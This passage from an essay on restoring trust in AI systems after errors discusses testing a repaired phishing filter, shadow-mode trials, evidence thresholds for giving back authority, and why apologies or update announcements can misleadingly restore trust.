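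The diagnosis has to be right, though. A language model can give a convincing explanation for a mistake even when the explanation is wrong, so asking the AI what went wrong is only a starting point. Somebody should then change the suspected cause and check that the error disappears.

A team can make up for a shortage of real examples by creating test cases of the kind the filter got wrong. It may see six password-protected attachments a day in real traffic, but it can create 300 in a laboratory and run them through the filter in an afternoon. There is some reason for optimism, since in Kisielewicz and colleagues' tests, the detector that missed many path traversal attacks caught nearly all of them when its training had included attacks of that kind.

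The test cases need to differ from the ones the developers used to fix the fault, or the filter may pass only because it has learned those cases. The team should also rerun older tests, because an update can break something that used to work. An updated model is technically a new system, so its predecessor's clean record is only indirect evidence about it. Participants in Pareek and colleagues' study treated news of an update only as a reason to trust the system more, although it was also a reason to check the system again.

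Laboratory cases may be easier than real ones, so the next stage is to run the AI on live cases without letting it act. Engineers often call this shadow mode. The filter records a verdict on each email, analysts make their own decision without seeing the verdict, and the team compares the two afterwards. The filter's mistakes do no harm, and the team collects evidence it couldn't get if the filter were switched off.

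The drawback is that people have to do all the work themselves during the trial. The comparison also depends on how accurate their answers are. If the filter and the analyst miss the same threat, the team will count the case as a success. If analysts catch 83% of threats, as in Microsoft's trial, a team would need a clean run of about 360 cases, not 300, to support the same claim.

Shadow mode has a good statistical basis, but the trust-repair experiments described here did not include it, so they can't show whether analysts would trust a filter more after seeing its results from such a trial. Jones and colleagues found that an adviser's good record made no detectable difference to people who had not learned the right answers, which is a reason to show analysts the trial results case by case.

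The AI can then regain authority over some tasks sooner than others. In the earlier break-even example, where a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors, review stopped being worthwhile below an error rate of 2.5% when an error cost 1,000 and below 0.25% when it cost 10,000. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 120 cases without an error to show that the AI meets the first standard, and about 1,200 for the second. A filter could therefore be allowed to quarantine emails again long before it is allowed to disconnect servers.

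Requiring 95% confidence is a cautious choice. A manager who wanted only to minimize expected loss could restore the AI's authority sooner, and might have to if analysts were falling behind on other alerts. Low-impact, reversible actions would still come first.

Setting these limits by rule is safer than letting people's trust decide. In Pareek and colleagues' experiment, the odds that people accepted the AI's answer on an unfamiliar picture were about 1.6 times as high if it had just identified a familiar one correctly. They used the answers they could check to judge those they couldn't. That is sensible when the AI is equally good at both, but a filter that performs well on crude phishing emails could regain analysts' trust on sophisticated ones without evidence that it detects those well.

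Gathering enough evidence is much harder for military targeting, because nobody should wait for 3,000 real strikes to find out whether a system's error rate is below 0.1%. Most of the evidence would have to come from exercises and from old imagery of sites whose identity investigators have since confirmed, and neither fully represents a new war. Even real strikes provide useful evidence only if somebody checks the results, which the military was slow to do after Minab. With such limited evidence, it would be hard to justify giving a system back any authority to act without approval.

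### Restoring trust in a system that is still unreliable

The main objection to verbal repair is that it can restore trust when it shouldn't. An apology or a promise does not change the AI. If it persuades people to rely on the AI again, they lose the protection their distrust gave them and will follow the AI's next mistake.

The invented model update shows how easily this could happen. People could not inspect the update, yet the announcement raised their trust above its original level. It did no harm here because the AI's accuracy had recovered anyway. Pareek and colleagues did not test the announcement on an AI that was still wrong 80% of the time, which is the most worrying case. A company that wants to keep its customers has an incentive to send such a message too early.

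Some researchers are willing to accept some deception. OwnYourAI summarises work suggesting that an apology that blames outside factors for an internal fault might be acceptable in certain settings, such as a navigation aid that needs to keep its users calm. This seems like a poor example, because a calm driver who trusts a faulty navigation aid may follow it into danger. It would be better to tell the driver which directions to ignore.

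*Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots produce the words of an apology because people do, and that they are probably not the kind of agent that can apologise. Ashktorab and colleagues list what philosophers expect of a serious apology, including accepting responsibility and committing to reform. The company behind the AI can do both, and it can also pay for the damage.

The best argument for verbal repair is that a truthful explanation can improve people's decisions. People who see an AI fail on one subject often become warier of it on subjects where it is still reliable. An explanation such as "The filter can't scan password-protected attachments, so send those to an analyst" should lower their trust in the filter's verdicts on those attachments and restore it in the others. An apology can't do that, because it has no information about where the AI is still reliable.

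The defence depends on the explanation being true, and people can't always tell whether it is. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair* (2025) found that a robot's apologies strongly restored people's ratings of its communication but only partly restored their ratings of its competence. For tasks in which the robot provides information, the paper recommends showing evidence, such as a photograph of the workspace, and letting people verify the result. Likewise, an analyst could check the test results for the repaired filter instead of relying on the company's assurance.

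A company can check its message by asking whether it could honestly have sent the same one with the fault still there. If it could, as with "We're sorry", the message gives people no reason to change how much they rely on the AI. A report that the filter caught all 300 new samples of the attack it had missed does give them a reason, because the company could not honestly say this if the fault remained.

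Researchers could apply a similar standard by measuring whether a message makes people follow more of an AI's right answers without following more of its wrong ones. Pareek and colleagues recorded whether participants accepted each answer but reported the messages' effects only on trust ratings, so it is unclear whether the most persuasive message improved anyone's judgement.
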